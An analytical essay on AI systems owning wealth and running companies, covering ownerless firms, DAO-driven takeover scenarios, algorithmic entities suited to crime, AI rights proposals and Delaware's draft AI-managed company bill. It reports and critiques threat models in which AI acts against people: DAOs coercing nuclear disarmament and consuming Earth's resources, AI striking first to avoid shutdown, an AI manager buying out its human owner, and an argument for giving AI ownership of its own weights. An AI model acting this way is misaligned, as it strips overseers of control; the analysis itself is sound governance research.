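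He allows one deliberate exception, a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematics. If the charity held 0.1% of the money, he reasons, the other 99.9% of the economy would still serve people. This is true at the start but might not last. If the charity reinvested all its income while people reinvested half of theirs at the same return, it would have as much money as all of humanity once it had grown a millionfold. That would take a very long time at present growth rates, and longer still if the charity actually paid for mathematics. But the example shows that a small ownerless sector stays small only if it spends its money or someone limits it.

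### A hundred layers of companies

Alexander worries that a long chain of companies could stop serving people even if there is a human at the end of it. Each company might serve the one before it almost perfectly, but if a hundred layers separate a mining company from the nearest human, small distortions could add up until the mining company does something no human wants. He mentions, as a possible early case, a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, where traders could profit from the time signals take to cross the ocean. He can't tell whose needs the platforms would serve.

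In a simple model of this worry, each layer passes on a fraction *q* of the owner's intent, so *n* layers pass on *q*ⁿ. At 99% per layer, about 37% of the intent remains after a hundred layers.

| Intent passed on by each layer | After 3 layers | After 10 layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 59.9% | 0.6% |

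Critch used the same arithmetic to argue against Christiano that it is unsafe to treat a nearly aligned system as an aligned one, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero.

The result depends heavily on the number of layers, and a hundred is a lot. Someone who saves through a pension fund that buys shares in the battery company is only two or three layers away from it, and at 99% per layer nearly all of her intent gets through. The model also assumes that nobody checks the outcome. An owner who sees what the last company in the chain is doing can complain directly, and if someone restored the original intent after every ten layers, it would never fall below 90%.

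Distortions also don't have to build up in one direction. If each layer's error were random and independent, a hundred of them would typically combine to about ten times the size of a single error, because many would cancel out. But the model may be more accurate here than it looks, because competition rewards errors that raise profits, so most of them would probably push the same way.

The model's greatest weakness is that it treats intent as a quantity, some of which is lost at each layer of ownership. An owner who wants both a profit and breathable air, and gets only the profit, has not received half of what she wanted. Alexander makes this point with a company that might destroy South America to make money. This would kill many of its shareholders, but the company was instructed to maximize shareholder value, which doesn't require keeping them alive. A commenter on Critch's essay made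 a milder version of the same complaint, that companies today pursue a high share price, which is not the same as the good of their shareholders. This kind of failure can happen with a single layer, so shortening the chain of owners would not help if the first instruction were wrong.

Alexander doesn't expect this future. He thinks a superintelligent AI is more likely to emerge suddenly from a laboratory, before anyone has time to build an entire economy around such systems.

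### Who would own the surplus?

When *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in 2025, readers on the forum LessWrong again discussed who would get the money. One commenter thought that entities run entirely by AI might well receive the same legal status as companies, but expected humans to own the surplus throughout the transition. The commenter argued that no powerful society would give very productive AI systems strong property rights until it was fairly confident that they shared human values.

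The commenter's optimism also required that no war be desperate enough to risk destroying humanity, and that AI systems be honest enough for owners to learn what their companies were doing. The commenter put the chance that AI capable of replacing humans would secretly scheme at perhaps 20%, and added about 10% for other kinds of serious lying. If all these conditions held, the commenter found it hard to see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, or why no politician would win votes by pointing out that everyone was starving. The more likely danger, in the commenter's view, was that a few people would end up with all the power.

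Another reader answered that AI systems might not need rights, because they could work through a human who lent them a bank account and a legal identity. Owners might also know about a danger and do nothing. AI companies already keep developing technology they consider dangerous, arguing that someone else will build it if they don't. This reader put the chance of gradual disempowerment, or of an extreme concentration of power that ends democracy, at around 40%.

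One of the paper's authors also replied, agreeing about the law but expecting competition to lead to AI systems making the decisions anyway. The author thought owners would be poorly placed to object, and admitted knowing very little about what the companies in their own portfolio were doing.

The first commenter granted that shareholders are ignorant but didn't think it had hurt them much. The commenter argued that people happily buy shares in companies they know almost nothing about because those companies mostly do work for their shareholders. This is a good answer as long as AI-run companies behave like today's. It is weaker if, as the paper argued, companies behave well partly because they still need human managers, workers and customers.

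### Receiving the profits and directing the firm

The LessWrong commenters were partly defending different claims. One is that human owners will be entitled to the profits of AI-run firms, and the other is that they will be able to direct those firms. The woman who inherited the battery company is entitled to all its profits, but she may have signed away the power to direct it, or may not understand the business well enough to know what to ask for.

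Profits give her some influence over the economy even if she never directs her firm, because spending her $10 million a year gives other companies a reason to make what she wants. Millions of passive owners spending their dividends could keep a fully automated economy producing food and houses, much as workers spending their wages do now. This is the best reason to think ownership protects people even when they pay no attention to what they own.

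A human owner benefits from a firm's profits only if she receives the money. If the AI system running the firm reinvests every dollar in new factories, she grows richer on paper but has nothing to spend. She needs the power to order a payment or replace the system, so her entitlement is worth only as much as her ability to direct the firm. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, draws a parallel with kings, who once owned everything and held absolute power but ended up as figureheads with little freedom to act and a very small part of the surplus. The kings' power and money went to other people, so the parallel shows that owners can lose both, but not that humanity can.

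If humans do keep both, very few people may hold them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that AI could concentrate power among a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, but finds little reason to think that those people would lose power too without misalignment. For that to happen, the few dozen people who control the leading AI companies and the dominant countries would have to compete with each other so hard that all of them lost. This is a strong objection to stories in which every human loses control, but it gives no reason to think that people who own no shares would benefit. Alexander hopes that governments and charities would give every citizen a few shares, and thinks the result would be very good, at least for a while. Those shares would give each citizen an income but almost no say in what the companies do.

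## The view that AI ownership is the dangerous step

Even a passive human owner may one day sell her company or spend its money, and if she never does, her heirs may. When an AI system controls wealth that no human can legally claim, no human has the right to make those decisions. The argument against AI ownership is that an economy could recover from careless human owners but perhaps not from having no human owners, because nobody would have the right to take the money back.

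An AI system can own wealth in a practical or a legal sense. It has practical ownership if it can use an asset and keep others from using it, for example because it alone knows the password to a digital wallet. Legal ownership also requires courts to enforce the claim. Today an AI system can come close to legal ownership only by running an ownerless firm.

### The Production Web with DAOs

Version 1d of the Production Web story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* takes place over about two years. On day 1 a company called CoinMart launches a digital currency, GasCoin, and wants people to trade in it so that its value rises. It gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use it to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which keep their assets and rules in software on a blockchain. Each DAO searches the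 web for parties who could profit from doing business together, introduces them by email and takes a cut in GasCoin. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60.

The DAOs find that better bargaining software would earn them more, so they buy computing power from human companies and experiment. By day 90, many of them can predict how human institutions behave, including the stock market. One sets up anonymous news sites and publishes true information about companies, chosen to make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150, the DAOs do business with almost every major company, and within six months mining and construction firms have begun building large, well-defended facilities for them.

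Between months 6 and 12, a DAO that has grown rich on the stock market buys controlling stakes in many major real estate companies. It builds free solar-powered houses, first with about 100,000 carpenters and later with robots, and reaches 100,000 houses a day. Many homeowners receive free cars and yachts, because they might otherwise demand regulation as house prices fall. In the second year a DAO persuades the nuclear powers to disarm, with armed drones visiting some of their leaders. Three DAOs then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, and people run out of farmland, water and oxygen, as they do in the slower versions.

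Critch doesn't explain what legal form the DAOs take or whether anyone owns them, so the last column below is an inference.

| Step | When | What the DAO must hold | Ownership it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn GasCoin by arranging deals | From day 1 | Digital money | Practical |
| Buy computing power | From the first weeks | Access to computers | Practical, if it pays in advance |
| Trade shares | From about day 90 | Shares and an account with a broker | Legal, or a nominee |
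| Commission mines and factories | By month 6 | Land, buildings and machines | Legal, or a partner firm that holds them |
| Buy controlling stakes in real estate companies | Months 6–12 | Voting shares | Legal, or a nominee |
| Cover the Earth with factories | Year 2 | Territory | Practical, backed by force |

The law matters most in the middle of this story. A company that sells computing time and is paid in advance has little reason to ask who the customer is. But a share is only a claim on a company, and it is worthless if the company and the courts refuse to recognize it. If the real estate companies refused to count the DAO's votes, the DAO could not yet force them to, though it could by the second year. Each factory then produces five more a day, so one factory would become about 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials, and legal title to the land would make no difference.

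A DAO could get around the law with a nominee, a person who holds the shares in name and votes as the DAO instructs. But the nominee might keep the shares for himself, and the DAO could hardly sue him without revealing the arrangement.

An ordinary company with human shareholders could take all these steps more easily than a DAO, because it already has a bank account and a legal right to buy shares. But its shareholders might take out the profits or order it to stop, while no shareholders in the story do either to the DAOs.

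### Why crime would suit companies without people

Critch's DAOs grow mostly through trade, but in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki expects software with its own companies to do best at crime. He defines an algorithmic entity as a legal entity in which an algorithm makes the decisions without any human involvement. The idea comes from Bayern's work on LLCs without members, but LoPucki's conclusion is much more pessimistic.

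A program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin needs no legal status to commit the crime or collect the money. But without legal status it cannot lease a building, open a bank account or sue a supplier, so it has trouble spending what it earns. A false human identity would help only a little, because creating one takes fraud and business partners expect to meet the same person more than once. A company is a far better disguise, because the program can form one legally and nobody is surprised when a company sends a different employee to each meeting. Outsiders may never learn that no human is in charge.

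Bayern had argued that a company of its own adds little to what software can do, since one willing human could sign whatever it needed. LoPucki replies that relying on a human limits the software, because even a very immoral person would refuse to do some things and the police can threaten her with prison. Software without empathy might refuse nothing, and no government can imprison it. These differences matter little to a bakery but a great deal to one of LoPucki's examples, a business that matches hired killers with customers and launders the fees through shell companies.

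An algorithmic entity can also copy itself by forming another company and installing the same program. If a court closes one copy, the rest continue. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban such entities. If a program had a company in each, one would survive on average. The chance that all ten jurisdictions adopted the ban would be only about 35% if their decisions were independent.

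### Four weaknesses in company law

LoPucki argues that four features of company law leave people exposed. One is that algorithms can lawfully control most kinds of legal entity in most countries. To test this in Delaware, he formed a corporation whose certificate gives it no board and makes an LLC its manager. The state accepted the filing, though no court has had to rule on it. He also studied eight jurisdictions outside the United States, including the Cayman Islands, Germany and India. All require a company to have at least one owner, but the owner can be another company. Several also require a human director or representative. LoPucki thinks that in most of these places an algorithm could hire someone to follow its instructions, with Switzerland and China as exceptions.

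Companies can also migrate to another legal jurisdiction. The law of the place where a company registers usually governs its internal affairs, even if it does all its business elsewhere. The European Court of Justice held that Denmark had to accept a company registered in Britain that planned to operate only in Denmark. To escape a new rule, a company can therefore merge into one registered abroad, or sell that company its assets, without moving its operations. Six of LoPucki's eight jurisdictions let companies both enter and leave by at least one such route, and only China and Japan allowed none. Delaware even lets a foreign company register there while it continues to exist under its original law, so it has a registration to fall back on if that law becomes unfavorable.

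Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. When LoPucki wrote, most US states didn't ask for the owners' names, so they couldn't tell the police who the owners were. The United States and 36 other countries had agreed that authorities should be able to get this information, but a bill to collect it had been pending in Congress for nine years.

The last weakness is that governments compete for company registrations, which brought Delaware more than a quarter of its revenue in 2005. A government that scrutinizes companies loses both the fees and the companies it wanted to regulate to a government that doesn't. *Self-Driving Corporations*, a paper on companies whose boards consist of machines, also warns that this competition weakens lawmakers' ability to respond. Still, a few US states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

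### Objections to LoPucki

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, quotes LoPucki's remark that "the survival of the human race may depend" on the question and calls this reaction "honest horror". He leaves the overall dangers for another time but points out that a company controlled by an algorithm is still subject to human law, so governments can regulate it and people can sue it. He also thinks abuse is a separate matter from legal form. People have used ordinary LLCs to hide who owns expensive apartments, but nobody concludes from this that the LLC statutes are absurd.

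This is a good answer for harms that a court can see and repair. Bayern's own example suggests that repair might be hard. A robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover who lives there and sue. Bayern asks whether a court that gave the house back to the seller should also let the seller keep the price. An online business might have made millions of sales before anyone challenged it. Bayern uses these difficulties to argue that courts would leave such companies alone, which is what worries LoPucki. LoPucki also thinks that only one state would need to permit them, because other states would almost certainly recognize its companies.

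The lawyer Matthew Scherer, to whom Bayern is responding, expects courts to reject the whole arrangement as contrary to the purpose of the LLC statutes. If Scherer is right, ownerless firms would be much less secure in the United States, though a firm that nobody challenges could still operate for years.

Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) objects that human-run corporations already behave much as LoPucki fears. It questions whether any government is willing to prosecute the people who run today's criminal firms, so the immunity AI systems would have "is basically already in place". This is an exaggeration, since some executives do go to prison. But LoPucki's argument does assume that the police are good enough to catch human criminals, since software would otherwise have no advantage over them.

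LoPucki accepts that governments might manage to regulate the algorithms directly, but assumes for the sake of argument that they won't. He also concedes that a government can seize whatever a company keeps on its territory, which matters a great deal for catastrophe stories. A fraud that runs on rented servers can move to another country overnight, but a mine cannot, and neither can the farms and factories of the DAO economy. Easy migration therefore protects an AI system most while it is still too small to threaten anyone's food supply.

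### How fast could AI-held wealth overtake human wealth?

Suppose AI-held capital grows at a constant rate *a* and human-held capital at a constant rate *h*. The ratio of AI-held to human-held capital then grows in proportion to *e*^(*gt*), where *g* = *a* − *h* and *t* is the time in years. If AI systems start with 0.1% of all capital, the ratio starts at 1 to 999. They hold half of all capital when the ratio reaches 1 to 1, which takes ln(999)/*g* years, or about 6.9/*g*.

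| Gap in yearly growth | Years to 1% | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 77 | 157 | 230 | 303 |
| 10 percentage points | 23 | 47 | 69 | 91 |
| 50 percentage points | 5 | 9 | 14 | 18 |

With a gap of 10 points, AI systems would hold less than a tenth of all capital for the first 47 years, then go from a tenth to nine tenths in the next 44. A government that waited until AI-held wealth looked large would have used half the time it had to act.

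AI systems can also manage capital for people, so it isn't obvious why AI-held wealth would grow faster than human-held wealth. The battery company's AI chief executive would earn the same return with or without human shareholders, so skill alone gives AI-held wealth no advantage. A gap would open only if something else made human-held wealth grow more slowly.

AI systems' capital might grow faster because people spend more of their income. If all capital earns 20% a year, AI systems reinvest everything and people reinvest half, the gap in growth rates is 10 points and AI systems reach half of all capital in 69 years. At a return of 5%, the gap is only 2.5 points and it takes about 276 years. As long as people live off their income and don't sell their capital, the gap can't exceed the return. The 14-year case would therefore need returns of at least 50% a year. Ordinary investments now earn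 far less than that, but such returns might be possible in an economy where robots build robots.

Taxes could widen the gap. An ownerless company would pay corporate tax like its competitors, but nobody would owe dividend or inheritance tax on it. A government could also close the gap with a yearly levy on AI-held capital. In this model, a levy equal to the gap would hold the ratio where it was, provided the government could find the capital.

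Theft would work faster at first, because a thief's gains depend on how much other people have. Suppose both kinds of capital earn the same return, but AI systems steal 1% of human-held capital every year. They would still need 69 years to reach half of the total, but they would pass 10% after about 10 years. LoPucki's argument about crime could therefore matter in a larger catastrophe, since crime is one of the few ways to grow a tiny share of wealth quickly. But 1% of the world's capital is worth trillions of dollars, and governments would surely notice losing that much each year.

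Legal limits could put either AI-owned or human-owned firms at a disadvantage. AI-held capital would earn less if the law kept it out of land or shares. But if a country required human approval for major decisions as a safety measure, and ownerless firms avoided the rule by registering abroad, human-owned firms would be slower and could fall behind.

None of this comes close to the speed of version 1d. For AI systems to go from owning 0.1% of all capital to owning half in two years, the ratio of their capital to everyone else's would have to grow about 32-fold each year. The DAOs must therefore have technology that human-owned firms lack, and the story doesn't fully explain why those firms lack it. CoinMart gave its bargaining software to everyone. The DAOs improve their copies through their own research, but their human customers could have done the same.

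### Rich AI systems that obey the law

Some stories in which AI systems grow rich end without human extinction. Scott Alexander describes one, based partly on conversations with Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI. People hand most of the economy to millions of AI assistants whose goals are close to human flourishing but diverge from it in unusual conditions. The assistants' goals differ enough that they find it useful to keep something like capitalism and democracy. They earn money, perhaps quickly becoming richer than humans, and pursue their goals within the law. They probably don't get one vote each, because somebody could win a close election by starting up 100 million copies. Humans end up poor and with little power but survive under the same laws as everyone else, a position Alexander compares to that of Native Americans in the United States today.

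Kokotajlo gave something like this about a 5% chance of working. A powerful group often respects a weak minority's rights because other groups fear they would be next. AI systems might see humans as so different from themselves that they wouldn't feel threatened if humans lost their rights. There may also be too few independent AI systems. If three to ten companies train all the leading models, the copies of each model might share the same values and act as one bloc. A few blocs could settle their differences by treaty and would have little use for courts or private property.

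AI ownership helps people in this ending because systems that own property have a reason to preserve property law, which also protects what humans have left. But that reason lasts only while the systems need the law to protect them from one another.

### AI systems that change the law

Wealthy AI systems might also change the law while still obeying it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Noam Kolt (2026) compares them to corporations, which gained legal recognition and then became powerful enough to shape the law for their own, sometimes antisocial, purposes. He warns that AI agents could do the same if they receive broad legal rights, including the right to form their own organizations. Each new organization could have the rights companies already have. LoPucki points out that in the United States these include the right to spend money on political campaigns.

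Kolt gives the example of an AI agent that helps write or enforce the rules on cryptocurrency, and might loosen them so that it or other AI agents could trade more freely. A government could respond by confiscating an agent's assets, canceling its registration or deleting it. Kolt doubts that these threats would deter AI agents, whose motives may be unlike those of people or companies. Confiscation can still be useful if it deters no one, because it stops the agent from spending the money. The greater difficulty, which Kolt also raises, is that people may be unable to disable agents more capable than they are.

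Kolt thinks the danger exists even without AI ownership. He expects AI agents to take a growing part in drafting, interpreting and enforcing the law even if they never receive broad rights, and people could gradually lose their say in it. A city government in Brazil used AI to draft legislation in 2023. A ban on AI ownership would keep AI systems from financing campaigns with their own money, but governments could still use them to draft laws.

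## The view that AI-run firms should have legal standing

Even under a ban on AI ownership, AI systems would still make deals, hire people and cause accidents, and somebody would have to answer for the results. On this view, the safest response is to give AI-run firms legal standing, so that each firm owns property, makes contracts and defends lawsuits in its own name. Most supporters base their case on giving victims somebody to sue and courts assets to seize, rather than on what AI systems deserve.

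Existing law works well enough when a known company uses an AI system and can pay for the system's mistakes. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian case from 2024 in which an airline's chatbot misled a passenger about a discounted fare. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

Other cases may leave a victim with nobody to hold responsible. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) takes two examples from *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025): an "escaped AI", which acts beyond its owner's control, and an "orphan AI", whose owner has disappeared. Brensing adds that an owner who is easy to find may still be only formally responsible if she had no real part in the AI system's decisions. Leibo and colleagues, who work mostly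 at Google DeepMind, suggest treating legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate to solve particular problems. For example, a legislature could make an AI-run firm liable for damages without letting it donate to politicians.

### Counting AI agents

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. Someone asks an AI assistant to fix a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a group of small, cheap agents that examine nearby networks. The connection improves, but three months later the FBI arrives because one of the agents used a defense contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, the other systems report that they followed instructions, and nobody can identify which one approved the use of that network. Even the number of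 agents is unclear, since the assistant and its copies might count as one agent or as eighteen.

Arbel and colleagues' A-corp, the human-owned, AI-run company, is meant to answer two questions that the story leaves open. One is which human is behind an act, which they call "thin" identity. An A-corp's digital certificate links it to its owners, much as "know your customer" rules tie a bank payment to a person. A court could then hold the owners liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

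The other question, called "thick" identity, is where one AI agent ends and the next begins. Arbel and colleagues think it matters because owners often won't be able to supervise their AI systems, so the law will have to influence the systems directly. A fine can do this only if it falls on the system that misbehaved and takes away something that system wants.

They expect A-corps to sort AI systems into stable units without anyone having to draw the boundaries. Whatever its goal, an AI system needs money, energy and above all computing power, and these would belong to the A-corp. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited powers to other AI systems. A manager that gave broad powers to a system with different goals could lose the company's resources, so it has a reason to choose its subordinates carefully and audit them. Managers will sometimes choose badly,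 and their companies will waste money, run out of computing power and close. The surviving companies should behave like single agents with consistent goals. Even if none of their AI systems cared about the law, these companies would try to avoid accidents because having to pay damages would leave them less to spend on their goals.

Legal standing would give courts something to fine, but it should worry anyone who relies on human ownership. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its top AI managers, which may not be those of its owners. The process they describe favors firms that pursue a goal consistently, and that goal could be to produce as much as possible, as in Critch's Production Web. Fines also deter an AI system more when it controls more wealth. If the battery company's owner takes out the whole $10 million profit each year, the AI system has only the firm's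 $20 million in assets to lose. If she leaves the profits in, the AI system has more reason to obey the law, but it also controls a growing fortune.

The article answers the charge that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment or create an AI oligarchy by arguing that AI agents will take over economic work whether or not the law offers them a new kind of company. Without one, it argues, nobody could count or trace these agents, and people would have no more control. This is a good answer to someone who would leave the law as it is. It is less convincing against someone who would require human approval for a firm's major decisions, since that rule would slow the handover to AI. A-corps might speed it up, because suppliers may hesitate to deal with an AI system whose authority is uncertain, and the certificate would remove that doubt.

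Arbel and colleagues also argue that too few firms would adopt the A-corp voluntarily, and consider making it compulsory. Being traceable helps honest firms attract customers but gives fraudulent firms no benefit, so a compulsory scheme would have to find the AI agents that operate outside it, which are the hardest to identify.

### Property as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein, two of the three people who proposed the A-corp, had already made a broader argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*. They reasoned that people who discover that a capable AI system's goals differ from their own will probably switch it off or retrain it. The system can foresee this, so it has a reason to act against them first, and people can foresee that too. Each side may end up attacking because it fears the other, even though both would prefer peace.

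A simple game with illustrative numbers shows the problem. In each cell, the first number is what people get and the second is what the AI system gets.

| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. So both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if neither had attacked.

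Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property. If trade is worth 2 to each side as long as the peace holds, peace gives each side 5. Attacking a peaceful partner still gives only 4, so neither side wants to strike first if it trusts the other. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a simple promise not to switch AI systems off would work as well, because the AI systems would have little reason to believe it. Trade consists of many small deals, which courts can enforce one at a time, and each deal gives both sides some evidence that the other will keep its word.

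Trade makes peace possible in this game but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because its payoff is 1 rather than 0. Peace also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the economic principle that a very skilled worker gains by leaving some tasks to others because her time is limited. An AI system that is better than people at everything would still hire them for tasks that weren't worth its computing power. The principle is correct, but it doesn't ensure that the wage would cover a person's food and housing. If AI systems could make better use of farmland, they might gain more by taking it than by trading with the people who live on it.

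Property may also make a later attack more attractive. An AI system that can keep its earnings can buy computers, factories and political influence, which would improve its chances in a conflict. If a successful attack became worth 6 in the game, the trade worth 2 would no longer prevent one. The argument therefore works best while people and AI systems are roughly equal in power, and that period might be short. Some critics would grant no rights until people have good evidence that AI systems share their values.

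*AI Rights for Human Safety* is also hard to reconcile with the A-corp, although two people co-wrote both. In the earlier argument, AI systems cooperate because they can keep what they earn. In an A-corp, the earnings legally belong to human owners, and an AI system benefits only from what those owners leave in the company. When owners take money out, as they usually do, the AI system has less reason to cooperate.

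*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than Salib and Goldstein. It argues that a superintelligent AI would try to take over mainly because people can turn it off. It proposes gradually giving the AI more rights, ending with inalienable ownership of its own weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and the computers it needs. The paper considers the objection that the AI might not stay loyal once it had these rights, and answers that it would respond to reasons because it had learned from all of human culture. This is a weak reason to give up the ability to turn the AI off, because many people have learned from human culture and respond to reasons without being loyal.

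*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) distinguishes between natural persons, whose rights a state must respect, and corporate persons, which a state creates and can dissolve. On this account, an AI-run corporation raises no off-switch problem because the government can already dissolve it. But dissolving a company ends only its legal existence. The software may still be running on computers that the government has to find, and it may have access to digital money, other companies or a human willing to act for it.

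### A human-controlled holding company

Brensing proposes to keep people in charge through two layers of ordinary companies. AI systems would run operating companies, each limited to a stated purpose, and a human-controlled holding company would own those companies and bear the final liability. The battery maker could be one operating company and a lithium trader another. If the trader caused trouble, the humans could close it without closing the battery maker. Brensing also mentions a similar plan by Okuno and Okuno for a series LLC, a company divided into compartments with separate assets and debts. A trial of Brensing's version using limited companies in the European Union is in preparation.

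Final liability gives the people in the holding company a reason to pay attention, which owners with capped losses often lack, but it doesn't give them more time or understanding. If they supervise a hundred operating companies that each make thousands of decisions a day, they will be in much the same position as the board members in the Production Web.

### Delaware's draft bill

The most detailed plan so far is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated June 2. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on November 19 that nobody had yet introduced it in the General Assembly. According to a report quoted by Jenkins (2026) in *Alternative Entities*, it is expected to be introduced in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it would need the votes of three fifths of the members of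 each house to pass.

The draft would allow AICs, the AI-managed companies described earlier, only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which participants can get exemptions from some state rules. An applicant describes its business, the risks and its plan for shutting down. A committee of ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice of the state's supreme court, normally decides within 30 days, and nobody can appeal its decisions in court. The secretary of state chairs the committee, administers the program and sets the minimum capital.

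| Subject | Rule in the draft | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Exactly one member, which may not be another AIC | No rule on who owns the member |
| Manager | An AI agent chosen by the member | The member can leave every decision to it |
| Capital | Enough to cover all debts plus a minimum amount | The draft gives no figure for the minimum |
| Business | Any lawful purpose except banking, described in a public filing | The member can amend the description |
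| Shutdown | The applicant swears that it can terminate the AI agent | Officials judge a written plan, without a required trial run |
| Time limit | 24 months for each test, 30 months for the program | No clause expressly dissolves a company when its test ends |
| Records | Kept for two years after the test and open to state officials | Mostly closed to the public |

An AIC could apparently trade only with other organizations. The draft allows a participant to test its product only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. This would protect consumers from an experiment, but it would also create a small group of AI-run companies that sell only to companies, possibly including each other, which is how the automated economy in the Production Web begins. This is hardly a danger in a supervised trial of a few firms, but a trial that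 excludes individuals would provide little evidence about whether AI-run firms serve ordinary customers well.

A company admitted more than six months into the program could not complete a full 24-month test before the program ended. If the General Assembly passed the bill in mid-2027, the program could run until mid-2030. The leading AI companies expect to have handed their own research over to AI by then, so lawmakers might need the results before they were available.

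Much of the evidence would also stay out of public view because, as Quinn points out, documents that participants give the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Officials could still share them with other agencies and foreign regulators, and the committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test. If the committee's main purpose is to find out whether AI-run companies are safe, outside researchers ought to be able to check its findings.

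### The AI manager and its owner

The draft would change the law of agency that DeMott described, under which software is an instrument and cannot be an agent. An AIC's manager must be an AI agent, and the draft makes this manager a legal agent of the company. The manager must document every action in a signed record. If the company loses its manager, the owner must take over and appoint another AI agent within 30 days.

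Because an AI agent's state of mind could be hard to prove in court, the draft would have courts presume that the agent intended whatever it did, along with any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. Courts would also presume that the agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training. For a model trained on much of the internet, that could be almost anything published about battery fires, so the company could hardly claim that it had never heard of the risk.

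The owner could read every record, change the AI agent's abilities and training, and take money out as long as enough capital remained. Only she could start a lawsuit in the company's name. She could also dissolve the company whenever she liked, unless the operating agreement removed that right. Under the draft, the agreement could not change some other grounds for dissolution, such as a court order, and it appears that it could not remove her right to change the AI agent's training. A passive owner of an AIC would therefore find it harder to sign away all her control than the owner of an ordinary LLC, though she could still choose not to use that control.

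### Who pays when an AIC causes harm?

An AIC is responsible for its own debts, and the draft protects the owner from claims that the company was merely her instrument or agent, provided it had adequate capital at the time. She loses this protection if she used the company for fraud or a willful violation of law, or let it do business that she knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. "Willful" here also covers people who should have known that their conduct was illegal. An owner can also be liable for her own conduct under other laws.

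Jenkins reports that Ann Lipton, who writes for the Business Law Prof Blog, questions whether the AIC would provide the protection its supporters intend. At least one provision in the draft supports this doubt, since it requires the owner to add money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalized and lets creditors enforce that duty.

Suppose the battery company were an AIC with $20 million in assets, no other debts and a minimum capital of $1 million. The warehouse fire leaves it owing $50 million. To be adequately capitalized again, it needs assets of more than $51 million, so the owner would have to contribute over $31 million. An ordinary LLC owner would owe nothing. But under another clause in the draft, the owner is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because she owns it. A court would have to decide which clause prevails, and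 therefore whether an AIC's owner has limited liability when the company's debts exceed its assets.

Even if the creditors won, they might not collect. Applicants to the sandbox must be companies, so the owner that owes the $31 million would itself be a company whose shareholders or members have limited liability. The state would check the company's finances when the company applied, but the draft doesn't expressly require it to keep enough money afterward to cover a disaster.

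Jenkins raises a more basic objection, asking why anyone would design a company to protect the owners of Skynet, the AI system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Supporters could answer that the ordinary LLC already protects them, with no minimum capital and no committee. This is true, but it also means that a careless owner would have little reason to choose the AIC. Businesses that did choose it would probably want its exemptions from other rules and a clear legal basis for the AI manager's decisions.

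Insurers could add another check. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as a new challenge for companies that insure directors and officers against lawsuits. An AIC has no directors, but the draft lets it buy insurance for itself and its owner. An insurer that might have to pay for the warehouse would want to know how the AI agent tests its batteries, and could charge more if it found the testing inadequate.

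### Must the ownership chain end in a human?

The draft seems at first to rule out ownerless firms. An AIC without a member dissolves automatically, and somebody must then pay its debts and close it. The member's death, bankruptcy or dissolution ends its membership. A member can transfer its interest only as a whole, to a qualifying person or company, and a public filing must name the new owner. Any other transfer is void.

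These rules cover only the AIC's immediate owner. That owner can be a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, and the draft doesn't require that a human own any of them. A nonprofit corporation could apparently qualify, although nobody owns a nonprofit. Read literally, the draft also lets an AIC avoid the ban on owning another AIC by owning an LLC that owns the second one.

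A firm might come to own itself. Suppose an engineer's LLC forms the battery company as an AIC. After two good years, the AI agent uses the profits to buy the engineer's interest in the LLC. The LLC still owns the AIC, so the filing doesn't change, but now the AIC owns the LLC, and no human has a claim on the profits. The LLC still has the right to retrain the AI agent or dissolve the company, but the AI agent now directs the LLC.

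The committee could prevent this by adding conditions for applicants, and the secretary of state's office can dissolve an AIC whose conduct is contrary to public policy or outside its approved plan. Other parts of Delaware law might also prevent it. But officials would have to notice the purchase, and the draft doesn't expressly require anyone to report a change in who owns the LLC. The member would still have a human representative, and the company's registered agent would still need a human in its office, but neither person would own the company or have any duty to supervise it.

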